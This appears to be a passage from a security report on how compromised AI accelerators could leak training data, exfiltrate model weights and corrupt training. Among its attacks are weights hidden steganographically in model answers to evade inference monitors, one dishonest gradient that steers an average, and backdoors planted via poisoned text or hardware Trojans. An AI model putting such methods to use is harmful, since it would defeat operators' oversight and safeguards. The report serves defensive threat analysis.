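*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) builds on this test, from an earlier attack called DAGER. It searches for inputs that lie close to the right part of the space, instead of accepting or rejecting each word outright. This makes the attack harder to defeat with noise. On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, it still scored above 70% for matching words at noise levels that reduced DAGER's score almost to zero. The passages were at most 256 tokens long.

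Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384. In each step, one group's gradient combined 131,072 tokens, eight times the width, and the total gradient across all groups combined more than a thousand times as many tokens as the width. Exact recovery by this test was therefore impossible from either gradient.

Some text can be recovered even beyond this limit. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed gradient. Li and Li tested the attack on GPT-J-6B, a 2021 model with a width of 4,096, using film reviews cut to 512 tokens. With batches of 16 reviews, which contain up to twice as many tokens as the model's width, their reconstructions scored 76.4 out of 100 for matching the original word sequences, compared with 31.6 for DAGER. They still recovered some text from batches of 128 reviews.

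These results make it hard to rule out some leakage from a single group's gradient. But Llama 3's sequences were 16 times as long as the longest reviews, and the attacks rely on gradients from the early layers, which only some chips have. Recovering text from the gradient summed over all 128 groups looks far less plausible.

Gradient inversion is an indirect way for a compromised chip to recover its own group's text, because the chip already has the activations from which it computes the gradients. It would be more useful for spying on other groups. In one common method of adding up gradients, each chip passes a running total to the next, so the first message a chip receives can contain only one group's gradient.

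### Checking whether a text was in the training data

In October 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University presented a hardware leak that reveals only whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Such attacks usually rely on the model's confidence scores, since models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, but *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) used only timing.

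AMX is a unit for AI arithmetic built into recent Intel server CPUs. To save power, the CPU switches AMX off in stages when it is idle. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 when it is not. An attacker who runs a program on the same CPU core can time their own AMX multiplication to tell whether another program has used the unit recently.

The model in the experiment had 24 layers but stopped after the twelfth if its confidence was already high enough. It stopped early more often on texts from its training data, so AMX went idle sooner. The researchers used this difference to tell training texts from others, and classified 81% of texts correctly. They identified 78% of the training texts and wrongly flagged 16% of the others.

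That error rate would be a serious problem in a search through many candidate texts. If one text in a hundred had been in the training data, only about 5% of the flagged texts would have been in it. The experiment also used a very small model, with a width of 256, and relied on the model's ability to stop early, which many language models lack.

The attack described in NC State University's press release, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, doesn't extract any text, although the title suggests data theft. An attacker must already have a copy of whatever they want to check. The attack could still matter, for example in a copyright dispute where a publisher wants to know whether a company used its books.

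The leak comes from the normal behaviour of an untampered CPU. Kalyanapu and colleagues argue that other chips that power down idle parts, including GPUs, could leak in similar ways, but they demonstrated the leak only on AMX. Intel confirmed the finding, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants on its servers. The researchers consider switching AMX off whenever the CPU changes tasks the most practical fix, but this increases power use by 2% to 12%.

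## How could stolen weights or data leave the data centre?

A compromised accelerator that has copied the weights still has to get them to the attacker. It has no internet connection of its own, so the attacker also needs control of other machines in the cluster, a nearby receiver, or someone who can carry hardware out.

### How long would a transfer take?

The weights of Llama 3 405B take up 810 GB, or 6.48 trillion bits. The time needed to send them is that number divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. The training text is larger, at about 33 TB, because it contains 15.6 trillion tokens and each needs 17 bits to identify it within the model's vocabulary of about 128,000.

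| Speed | Whole model (810 GB) | One chip's slice (6.3 GB) | All the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.8 hours | 51 seconds | 3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 75 days | 14 hours | 8 years |
| 1 kbit/s | 205 years | 1.6 years | 8,400 years |

If 128 chips, one in each position, had separate paths out, they could send their slices at the same time. At 1 kbit/s each, they would finish in 1.6 years instead of 205, but sharing one path would save no time.

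Even 1.6 years is too long for a theft during training. When the run ends, the chips are used for other work and no longer hold the model, so the attacker would need to store a copy somewhere.

A thief limited to 1 Mbit/s could not realistically take all the training text and would have to select part of it. Sending a billion tokens of something valuable, such as examples the company had paid experts to write, would take about five hours. But the compromised chip would need a way to recognise those tokens among trillions of others.

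### The ordinary network and the management network

The fastest way out is the data centre's own network. Each GPU in Meta's cluster had a 400 Gbit/s link, which could carry 810 GB in about 16 seconds, but those links lead to other servers in the cluster. To send data outside, an attacker would normally need to control the host, as Lin and colleagues did from a GPU in *GPUBreach*, and then a machine that is allowed to send data out. After that, the main obstacle is any limit on outgoing traffic.

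The attacker might hide the data in traffic that the operator expects. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for monitoring clusters, warns that message timing and message headers can carry hidden data. Someone would still have to record that traffic outside the cluster.

The management network is another route, and an accelerator may be able to reach it without the host's help. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes a management bus that connects the BMC to other parts of the server, including the GPU board. Devices on this bus don't have to prove their identity, so a tampered part could attack the BMC directly. Some BMCs have their own network port, while others share the host's, which puts them behind access rules written for the server.

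NVIDIA's security team found 18 flaws in one widely used BMC software package and gained control of the host from the BMC. The team's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that BMCs often run outside normal security monitoring and advises operators to put them on an isolated network. The attacker would then also need a machine that connects that network to the outside. However, Moore found 83,659 BMCs reachable from the public internet, though the count doesn't show how many belong to AI clusters.

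### Weights hidden in a model's answers

A company that sells access to a model has to send the model's answers out of the data centre. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has taken over a server that produces these answers and can read the weights on it. The attacker can't carry anything out, and the operator inspects outgoing traffic. The attacker therefore opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them, a technique called steganography. For example, the choice between two equally natural words can signal a 0 or a 1.

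The time needed is the compressed size of the model divided by the usable outflow:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data, and N is the number of accounts the attacker controls.

Brown and colleagues consider a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each. The attacker has 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and can use a tenth of the text's bits to carry the weights. Sending the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing them to a thirty-second of their size would cut this to 188 days. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of finishing undetected from 0.2% to 83%. If each account also received one image a day,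 sending the compressed weights would take less than four days.

The number of accounts and the chance of detection are both assumptions, and the model leaves out that a busier attacker is probably easier to catch. It also describes a server with customers. A compromised chip could use this path in a server that runs the finished AI model, but not in a cluster used only for training, which has no customers.

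The operator can limit how much stolen data an attacker can hide in a model's answers by generating the same answers again on a trusted server and comparing them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate that this would leave an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

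Small secrets, such as encryption keys, can still leak past a monitor. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested an attacker who knew the random seed used to pick each word. On one model, their monitor failed to detect a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 responses. At that rate, leaking even a heavily compressed copy of Llama 3 405B would take about 15 trillion tokens of responses, roughly the size of its training set. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or some 30 responses of the length they tested. If that key protected a stored checkpoint, an attacker who obtained the encrypted file some other way could read the whole model.

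### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model has to work well immediately. A thief can compress a model so much that it is badly damaged, then repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way.

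They tested the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
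| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The main result is that compressing the smaller model to 1.15 bits per weight lowered its exam score by only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The exam score may understate the damage, because the model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its loss rising from 3.28 to 3.69.

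Repairing the smaller model took a billion tokens of training, about 0.014% of the amount used to train the original. The same training applied to random weights gave a score no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge came from the compressed weights, not the repair. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, training on a billion tokens would take roughly 1,700 hours on one H100, or 13 hours on 128 of them. Anyone able to carry out the theft could easily get that much computing time, but nobody has shown that a billion tokens would be enough to repair a model of that size.

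The larger model lost far more, but it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, so the results don't show whether larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect they are easier, and suggest that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They base that figure on the average error in the weights and did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. Most weights are close to zero, so a small average error is weak evidence that it could.

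If 1.15 bits per weight were enough for Llama 3 405B, the stolen copy would shrink to about 58 GB and take five days instead of 75 to send at 1 Mbit/s. Each chip could compress its own slice, because the method works on small groups of weights. But compression would take chip time away from training, and the operator might notice.

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, worked less well than they hoped because an attacker could easily undo it for a single layer, though recovering a whole model was much harder. The most promising defence was a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it,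 and it can only help trace a theft after it happens.

### Data hidden in checkpoints

A compromised chip could also hide stolen training text in the model's weights. Changing the least significant bit of a weight has almost no effect on the model. One chip's slice of Llama 3 405B contains about 3.2 billion weights, so these bits could hold 400 MB of text, or about 186 million tokens.

The attacker would then need a copy of the checkpoint, which is easy to get if the company publishes its weights, as Meta did with Llama 3. Otherwise the attacker needs access to the stored checkpoints, which would also let them steal the model directly. Later training, or rounding the weights to fewer bits, would probably erase the hidden text.

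### Radio and other emissions

Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, built a hardware Trojan that leaks weights by radio. It is meant for small devices with both an AI accelerator and a Wi-Fi transmitter. Each Wi-Fi message begins with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise, and the Trojan alters this pattern slightly to carry one byte of the weights. The intended receiver does not detect the change, but an attacker within Wi-Fi range collects about 3,100 bytes a second.

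The models ranged from 61 KB to 22 MB and took between 20 seconds and just under two hours to send. With a strong signal, all the stolen models were as accurate as the originals. With a weaker signal, about 7 bits in 10,000 arrived wrong, and every model except the smallest lost much of its accuracy. Receiving the weights nine times and taking a majority vote on each bit restored the accuracy but took nine times as long.

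At this speed, sending the 810 GB of Llama 3 405B would take about eight years, and sending one chip's slice would take 24 days. But data-centre accelerators don't normally have a Wi-Fi transmitter, so they produce no ordinary radio traffic that could hide the weights. An attacker would have to place a receiver within range and add a transmitter, which is easier to find than a small change to an existing one.

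The Trojan's small size is the more transferable finding, as it added only about 1% to the logic in use on the test chip. But the prototype left out the AI accelerator and received the weights from outside, so the experiment tested the radio link, not the theft of weights from a working accelerator's memory.

Ordinary components can also act as transmitters. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the AI-risk research institute MIRI, describes an experiment that used the radio noise of standard memory chips to send 100,000 bits a second through 15 cm of concrete. Sending one slice of Llama 3 405B at that speed would take six days. The metal case of a desktop computer cut the range to about three metres, and a data centre has thousands of other machines making similar noise.

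Other paths in the survey include sound, power cables and cooling water. Software alone has sent about 1 kbit/s through a power line by varying a CPU's power use. Several of the faster methods need purpose-built transmitters. MIRI includes them because it is considering a data centre whose owner is the suspect and can install hidden equipment, which an outside attacker would find much harder. MIRI estimates that metal enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors could hold the leakage to a few kilobits a second for less than 1% of the hardware's cost. At 5 kbit/s, the uncompressed weights of Llama 3 405B would take 41 years to send.

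### Reading weights from an untampered chip

An attacker with the right equipment may be able to steal weights without a compromised chip by measuring a processor's electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers it is handling. The attacker records the emissions during many calculations with known inputs, and can then test which value of a weight best explains the measurements.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered model weights with a probe placed on the GPUs of two small NVIDIA Jetson computers. They recovered 9,564 parameters from one computer, after ten days of recording and one to two days of preparing the data. Each weight then took about six minutes to work out. At that rate, 405 billion weights would take more than four million years on one machine, although the work can be divided among many.

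They expect larger GPUs to be harder to attack, because the work is spread over more processing units and the attacker may need several probes. The two Jetsons had one and eight of these units, compared with 132 in an H100.

A later experiment needed no contact with the chip. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, behind glass, while the card ran a small language model. They assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one of three test weights, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. They say the method is not yet practical for stealing weights and that metal shielding would stop it.

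Both experiments needed many recordings of the same weight, so a finished model is a better target than one in training, whose weights keep changing.

None of these experiments measured an H100 or a similar chip. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such measurements, and says independent researchers can't easily check because the designs are secret. The lack of a published attack on data-centre chips is therefore only weak evidence that they are secure.

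### Carrying the data out

The simplest way is to carry the data out of the building. A single solid-state drive can hold 810 GB, so an insider who can copy a checkpoint onto one doesn't need a compromised accelerator.

HBM loses its contents when the power is cut, so removing the accelerator would achieve little. An attacker could add a flash memory chip to the board to store the slice, and a chip smaller than a fingernail could hold 6.3 GB. Someone would then have to collect the card. Failed cards often go back to a supplier for repair or replacement, so an accomplice at the repair company might be enough. An operator can block this route by destroying failed cards on site, but would give up any refund or repair.

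## Could one accelerator's wrong arithmetic damage a model or plant a backdoor?

Even without an attack, faulty accelerators sometimes produce wrong results without signaling an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. These accidents show how wrong arithmetic affects a model in training, which helps in judging what a saboteur could do with one chip.

### How often accelerators miscalculate

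*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one chip in a thousand in Google's data centres silently corrupts data because of a defect that factory tests missed. Across eleven computing platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer generations were not clearly better. Meta (2025) also reports one fault per thousand devices. At that rate, the 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3 405B would have included about 16 defective ones.

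A defective chip gives wrong results only occasionally. Google added checks to thousands of training jobs and measured how often known-defective accelerators made errors. The median chip made one error in about 1,100 hours (45 days) of checked time.

Large training runs use so many chips that these errors become routine. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites six incidents in 54 days of Llama 3 training, and one every week or two for Google's early Gemini models.

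Such counts include only the errors that somebody noticed. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a checking system on ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. They found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, only three of which had caused a visible failure. At that rate, a cluster the size of Meta's would have an incident every five days but a visible failure only about once a month.

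Silent data corruption affects accelerators from more than one vendor. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's account of adding AMD accelerators to its data centres, lists it among the faults that appeared once the company used them at scale.

### What the errors do to a model

The most realistic evidence comes from fifteen servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because they made arithmetic errors without reporting them. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained the same model on a faulty server and a healthy one at the same time. Their software ensured that healthy servers produced identical results, down to the last bit, so any difference came from the fault.

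On the worst server, nearly 3% of the values in one part of the forward pass were wrong, while three servers made no errors in that test. The error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their overall size. The training loss looked the same on the faulty servers as on the healthy ones, but the difference between their weights grew steadily. Ma and colleagues concluded that the faults had pushed the models towards different solutions with about the same loss.

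They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on six sets of questions. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and the models' answers differed from its model's no more than if the training examples had been reordered. But on one server, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading-comprehension set, and the finished model scored zero instead of 91%. When the loss jumped earlier, the model recovered before training ended.

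In these experiments, a faulty server trained the whole model alone. Llama 3's layout averages gradients from 128 groups of accelerators, so a 5.1% error in one group's gradient would change the average by less than half a percent.

Altenbernd and colleagues studied more severe errors by flipping bits in matrix multiplications while training models of up to 1.3 billion weights on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, measurably worsened the loss. Errors in the backward pass did far more harm than errors in the forward pass because they directly corrupt the gradients.

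The damage depended heavily on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, their smallest model had a loss of 4.30 without faults. Faults in one step in a thousand made no difference, and faults in one step in a hundred raised the loss only to 4.33, but it reached 4.77 with faults in one step in ten and 7.38 with faults in every step. In runs of 10,000 steps, a fault about once every hundred steps set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The researchers deliberately chose damaging faults and made them much more frequent than in real clusters. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which simulated thousands of permanent GPU faults, also found that training tolerated rare errors but failed when certain circuits were faulty.

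Most wrong values caused by hardware faults look like valid numbers. Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated faults in the individual logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU and collected about 600 million wrong values (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026). Only 1% were infinities or NaN ("not a number"), the special values that training software often screens for. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary but incorrect numbers.

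An error's immediate effect is also a poor guide to its lasting harm. Language models use attention, which compares a "query" from each token with "keys" from other tokens to decide which of those tokens matter. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two small models during training. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps, which later training largely repaired. A saboteur who knew this could do lasting damage without causing a spike that engineers would notice.

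Meta is more worried than these results might suggest. It argues that models can't absorb silent errors in most realistic cases and that engineers may need weeks or months to notice corrupted gradients, but its article gives no measurements of the damage. The experiments suggest that rare errors usually do little damage, while frequent or badly placed ones can ruin a model.

### How operators find the faulty chips

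Testing chips before training misses many defective ones. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, on eight machines that had already corrupted training runs, and the tests caught only two. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. Only a quarter of the faults had appeared in testing before use, and 40% emerged about a year after installation.

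The errors are also hard to reproduce. On a GPU known to be faulty, Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times, and only one run went wrong. ByteDance's engineers restarted a large run ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of the restarts, at different steps.

Google therefore looks for errors during training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes repeating any step whose measurements looked suspicious. Google repeated 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware errors, or about one in every 6,700 training steps. Finding the chip responsible took a few minutes, down from many hours in earlier runs.

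A malicious chip that made occasional errors would look much like these defective ones, and the operator would probably replace it without learning about the tampering. Mitra and colleagues report that Google sends fewer than 10% of its detected defective chips back to vendors for detailed analysis, and that the vendors can't reproduce the fault in 36% of those. Replacing the chip would still end the sabotage if no others were compromised. But if the attacker had altered the chip's design, the replacement would have the same flaw.

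### One dishonest worker in an average

A deliberate attacker can choose the error instead of leaving it to chance. Suppose n groups of accelerators each send a gradient, and the training software averages them. Blanchard and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a single dishonest sender can make the average equal any value U. The sender only has to submit

n × U − (the sum of the other gradients).

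The other groups' gradients cancel when the software adds them, leaving n × U, which it divides by n to get U. For example, if three honest groups send 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, the average with an honest fourth group might be 0.2. To make the average −0.2 instead, a dishonest fourth group sends 4 × (−0.2) − 0.5, which is −1.3. All four groups then move the weight in the wrong direction.

An attacker can push the average gradient in a chosen direction without knowing the other gradients, but must know them to make the average exactly U. One compromised chip can alter the average only for its own slice of the model.

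The attack's weakness is that reversing the average of 128 groups takes a gradient roughly 20 to 250 times as large as a normal one, depending on how much the groups' gradients usually differ. Engineers routinely track the overall size of the gradient, so they would probably notice such a change if it affected much of the model. They could also replace the plain average with a rule that discounts outliers.

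Ordinary training software limits the damage too. Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its size exceeds a set limit, which keeps the training step to a normal size. However, a large enough malicious gradient still determines the step's direction, because clipping shrinks the other accelerators' contributions by the same factor.

A second limit comes from Adam, a widely used method for updating weights. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradients and another of their squares, then divides the first by the square root of the second. With the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, a new gradient g counts for a tenth of the first average and a thousandth of the second. If g is enormous, the result is close to 0.1g ÷ √(0.001g²), or about 3.2. The weight moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate in that step, however large g is, and by smaller amounts in the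 steps that follow. To change a weight a lot, the attacker would have to repeat the attack, risking detection each time.

An infinite gradient instead causes clipping to set all the gradients to zero, so the step's work is lost. This happens because clipping multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by the overall size, and a finite limit divided by infinity is zero. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this on a single GPU. They argue that one faulty replica could waste a step for thousands of devices in the same way, though they didn't test it on a cluster. The fault would be easy to notice, because software can check for an infinite gradient at every step.

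### Errors small enough to pass as noise

Honest gradients vary from group to group, so an attacker could keep the false gradient within that normal variation and push the weights in the same direction at every step.

Let σ be the typical difference between one group's gradient for a weight and the average of all the groups. If the attacker adds σ to one group's gradient, the average of n groups shifts by σ/n. Even without an attack, the average varies by about σ/√n. With 128 groups, the shift is only about an eleventh of that variation, so nobody could recognise it in a single step.

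Over many steps, the push adds up faster than the honest variation. Honest variation points in random directions and partly cancels, so after T steps it adds up to about √T × σ/√n. The push doesn't cancel, so it adds up to T × σ/n. The two are equal after n steps, in this case 128. After 10,000 steps, the accumulated push is about nine times as large as the accumulated variation.

This calculation leaves out the way training corrects itself. If the attacker pushes a weight that the model needs for ordinary text, the loss rises and the honest gradients pull the weight back. The weight settles where the two forces balance, and the damage may be slight because the attacker supplies only one of 128 gradients. The honest gradients offer little resistance, however, if the change affects only inputs that almost never appear in the training text. Small, steady errors are therefore better suited to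 planting a hidden trigger than to causing a general loss of ability, provided the attacker knows which way to push.

Such errors would be hard to see in the loss. Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed from that of an unaltered run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Loss also varies across uncompromised hardware. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, Meta counts models trained on AMD and NVIDIA chips as numerically equivalent when their losses differ by no more than 0.3%.

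### Changing other chips' contributions

A compromised accelerator may be able to falsify more than its own gradients, because in many clusters the accelerators also add up one another's gradients. A common method is ring all-reduce. In Llama 3's layout, the 128 chips that held the same slice of the model could form a ring. Each chip would divide its gradients into 128 parts of about 25 million numbers.

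1. Each chip sends one part to the next chip in the ring.
2. The next chip adds its own numbers for that part and passes the running total on.
3. After 127 passes, each chip holds the finished total for one part.
4. The chips pass the finished totals around the ring until all of them have every part.

Suppose the first two chips contribute 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is compromised. It receives 0.3 and should add its own 0.3, then pass on 0.6. If it passes on 0.3 instead, it has effectively erased the first two contributions, and the number looks normal. The next chip receives only a sum, which doesn't show whose contributions are missing. Passing on sums also makes it harder to screen out falsified gradients, since no chip receives all the gradients separately.

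Error checks on the links between chips would not catch a wrong number sent by a compromised accelerator, because they confirm only that the number arrived as sent. Lei and colleagues found no silent errors caused by communication, and they suggest that these checks are the reason.

Meta's layout gives a compromised chip a more direct method. Each chip updated its own 25 million or so weights and sent the results to its counterparts in the other groups. A compromised chip could receive the correct total, discard it and send out weights chosen by the attacker. All 128 groups would then hold the same false weights, so comparing their copies would not reveal the change. The gradient in that step would also look normal.

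Those 25 million weights are only 0.006% of the model, but changing a few weights can do damage. In *GPUHammer*, a single flipped bit ruined an image-recognition model. A large language model may be more robust, and if it suddenly lost ability, engineers would return to an earlier checkpoint. An attacker who wanted a lasting effect would have to choose changes that passed the company's tests.

### Spoiling a run, weakening a skill or planting a trigger

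An attacker's goal determines how much they need to know about the model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

| Aim | What the attacker must know | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the run | Only that the chip is training a model | Large errors are visible, and the operator can replace the chip |
| Weaken one skill | Which text exercises the skill, or which weights support it | Honest training repairs the damage, and tests may reveal it |
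| Plant a backdoor | The trigger and the wanted response, plus a way to alter the training text or calculate changes to the weights | The weights keep changing, and later training may erase the backdoor |

Spoiling a run is the only one of these aims that a simple circuit might achieve. The circuit could wait for a long series of matrix multiplications and then corrupt an occasional result in the backward pass. The attacker would not need to know anything about the model or the company training it.

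The resulting confusion could do more harm than the errors themselves. Zheng and colleagues estimated that finding a defective GPU by the usual method of rerunning the software would take nearly three times as much computing as the whole training run if the fault visibly affected the loss only 0.01% of the time. ByteDance built a faster system for this reason, and Google's method of repeating suspicious steps should also shorten the search. An attacker could still gain months if the company blamed its own software first, as Zheng and colleagues say engineers usually do.

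Weakening a chosen skill is much harder. An attacker who fixes a circuit at the factory can't know which weights will support, say, programming in a model that doesn't exist yet. Those weights would also be spread over many chips, and a chip may receive a different slice of the model after a restart. Random errors would not weaken one skill in particular either. Most of the models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on faulty servers lost no particular skill.

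The attacker could instead target certain kinds of text, such as program code. Malicious firmware on a chip in the first or last pipeline stage could look for tokens common in code and corrupt the gradients only for those passages. It could look for the same tokens throughout training because the numbers that represent them stay fixed, even though the weights change. This would affect only one group's share of the text, and the other 127 groups would still train the model to write code. The effect would probably be small unless the attacker controlled chips in many groups.

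Planting a backdoor through the weights requires the most knowledge. The attacker has to work out which weights to change and by how much, and the answer may be wrong a day later because training keeps changing the weights. Training a copy of the model elsewhere would not solve this, even with the same code and data. Ma and colleagues found that small hardware errors made otherwise identical runs drift apart, so the copy's weights would not match those of the real model.

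Planting a backdoor becomes easier near the end of training, when the weights change slowly. An attacker could steal the nearly finished model, calculate a backdoor for it, and send the changes back to the compromised chips. This would require enough compromised chips to cover the model, and a way to get weights out and instructions in. Anyone with that much access might find it simpler to alter the saved checkpoint.

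An attacker who changed the training text would not need to know the weights. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues) describes earlier research that planted backdoors by adding malicious examples to a model's training data. If a compromised part replaced some ordinary text with such examples, the cluster itself would calculate the gradients needed for the backdoor. These gradients would look normal because they would be correct for the altered text.

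An attacker who controls a single accelerator would struggle to alter the training text. In Llama 3's layout, eight chips shared the work of each pipeline stage, and both the first and last stages used the text, so the attacker would have to change it consistently in several places. The hosts that load the text are better targets, and an attacker may be able to take one over from its GPU, as in *GPUBreach*. Even one group's share of the text is large enough to hold many malicious examples. Repeating the calculation on another chip would not expose the change if that chip received the same altered text.

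### Hardware backdoors in finished models

Researchers have built hardware backdoors for models that have finished training. Warnecke and colleagues put a hardware Trojan into the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, a commercial AI accelerator design. The Trojan made a traffic-sign recognition system mistake stop signs for right-of-way signs when a small pattern appeared in the image.

Their attack has four stages:

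1. Someone in the supply chain adds the Trojan to the accelerator. It does nothing yet, because the model it will attack may not exist.
2. After the accelerator is in use, the attacker obtains the trained model and calculates a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible.
3. The attacker loads the changed weights into the Trojan, for instance through a remote update or during a visit to a workshop.
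4. When the accelerator runs that model, the Trojan recognises the chosen weights as they arrive and replaces them with the malicious ones.

The backdoor changed 30 weights, or 0.069% of the model, and the trigger pattern covered 6.25% of the image. Warnecke and colleagues report that the trigger worked reliably and that the Trojan enlarged the circuit by only 0.24% without slowing the accelerator. The stored model remained unchanged, so checking the file or searching its weights for backdoors would find nothing.

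The traffic-sign model had only about 43,000 weights. If a backdoor in Llama 3 405B had to change the same proportion of weights, it would change about 280 million, or roughly 2 million on each of the 128 chips that hold one copy of the model. Storing those changes would take about 4 MB per chip, which is much more than a small circuit could hold but would fit easily in HBM. A large model might need a much smaller proportion, but the traffic-sign experiment can't show whether it would.

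This design would not work on a model in training. The Trojan has to recognise particular weights, and training changes them at every step, so its list would soon be out of date. It also replaces the weights only inside the accelerator, so even if it still recognised them, the model that the company saves would not contain the backdoor.

HAMLOCK (2025) and FINN-Tro (2026), two later hardware backdoors, also act on finished models. None of these three attacks shows that a compromised accelerator can plant a backdoor during large-scale training. Ma, Altenbernd, Xia and their colleagues didn't show this in their training experiments either, because they studied accidental or random errors and did not try to create a trigger.

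A Trojan like Warnecke's affects only the machines that contain it, so an attacker who wanted to manipulate a widely used model would need to compromise many of the servers that run it. A backdoor planted in training would be copied with the weights to every server, including those with uncompromised chips, but the company could look for it in the saved model before release.

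## What does attestation prove about an accelerator?

Attestation is a signed report that proves a device's identity and lists the firmware it loaded. The report should expose accelerator firmware that someone replaced in a warehouse or through a hijacked management controller. It would not expose an altered circuit, because it covers only the code the chip loaded.

### How the check works

The process begins in the factory. If everything matches, it ends with a server receiving the keys to an encrypted model or dataset.

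1. During manufacture, the vendor installs a secret key that is different in every chip, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it runs a small program built permanently into the silicon. This program checks the vendor's signature on the next piece of firmware and records a hash of it, a short number that changes if even one bit of the code does. Then it runs that firmware, which does the same for the piece after it.
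3. A verifier, which is a program on another machine, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the recorded hashes and sends them back.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the hashes with reference values from the vendor.
6. If they match, a key server releases the decryption keys.

Without the random number, an attacker could record a good report, change the firmware and send the old report again.

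The order in step 2 matters too. The chip records each piece of firmware before running it, so a malicious piece can falsify the entries that follow but not its own. Many designs enforce this by combining the hashes into one running value:

new value = H(old value, H(next piece of code))

H is the hash function. Firmware can add to the running value but can't set it back to an earlier one, because that would require finding an input that produces a chosen hash, which no known computer could do in a reasonable time. Nothing measures the permanent program that starts the chain. That program and the hardware that protects the identity key are the root of trust, and a flaw in either can invalidate every report the chip signs.

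NVIDIA's scheme combines the GPU's report with evidence from the host's CPU, which runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine whose memory the rest of the host can't read. Intel calls this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's online attestation service checks the evidence from both chips against known-good values. The virtual machine then receives the keys that decrypt the model and passes the model to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

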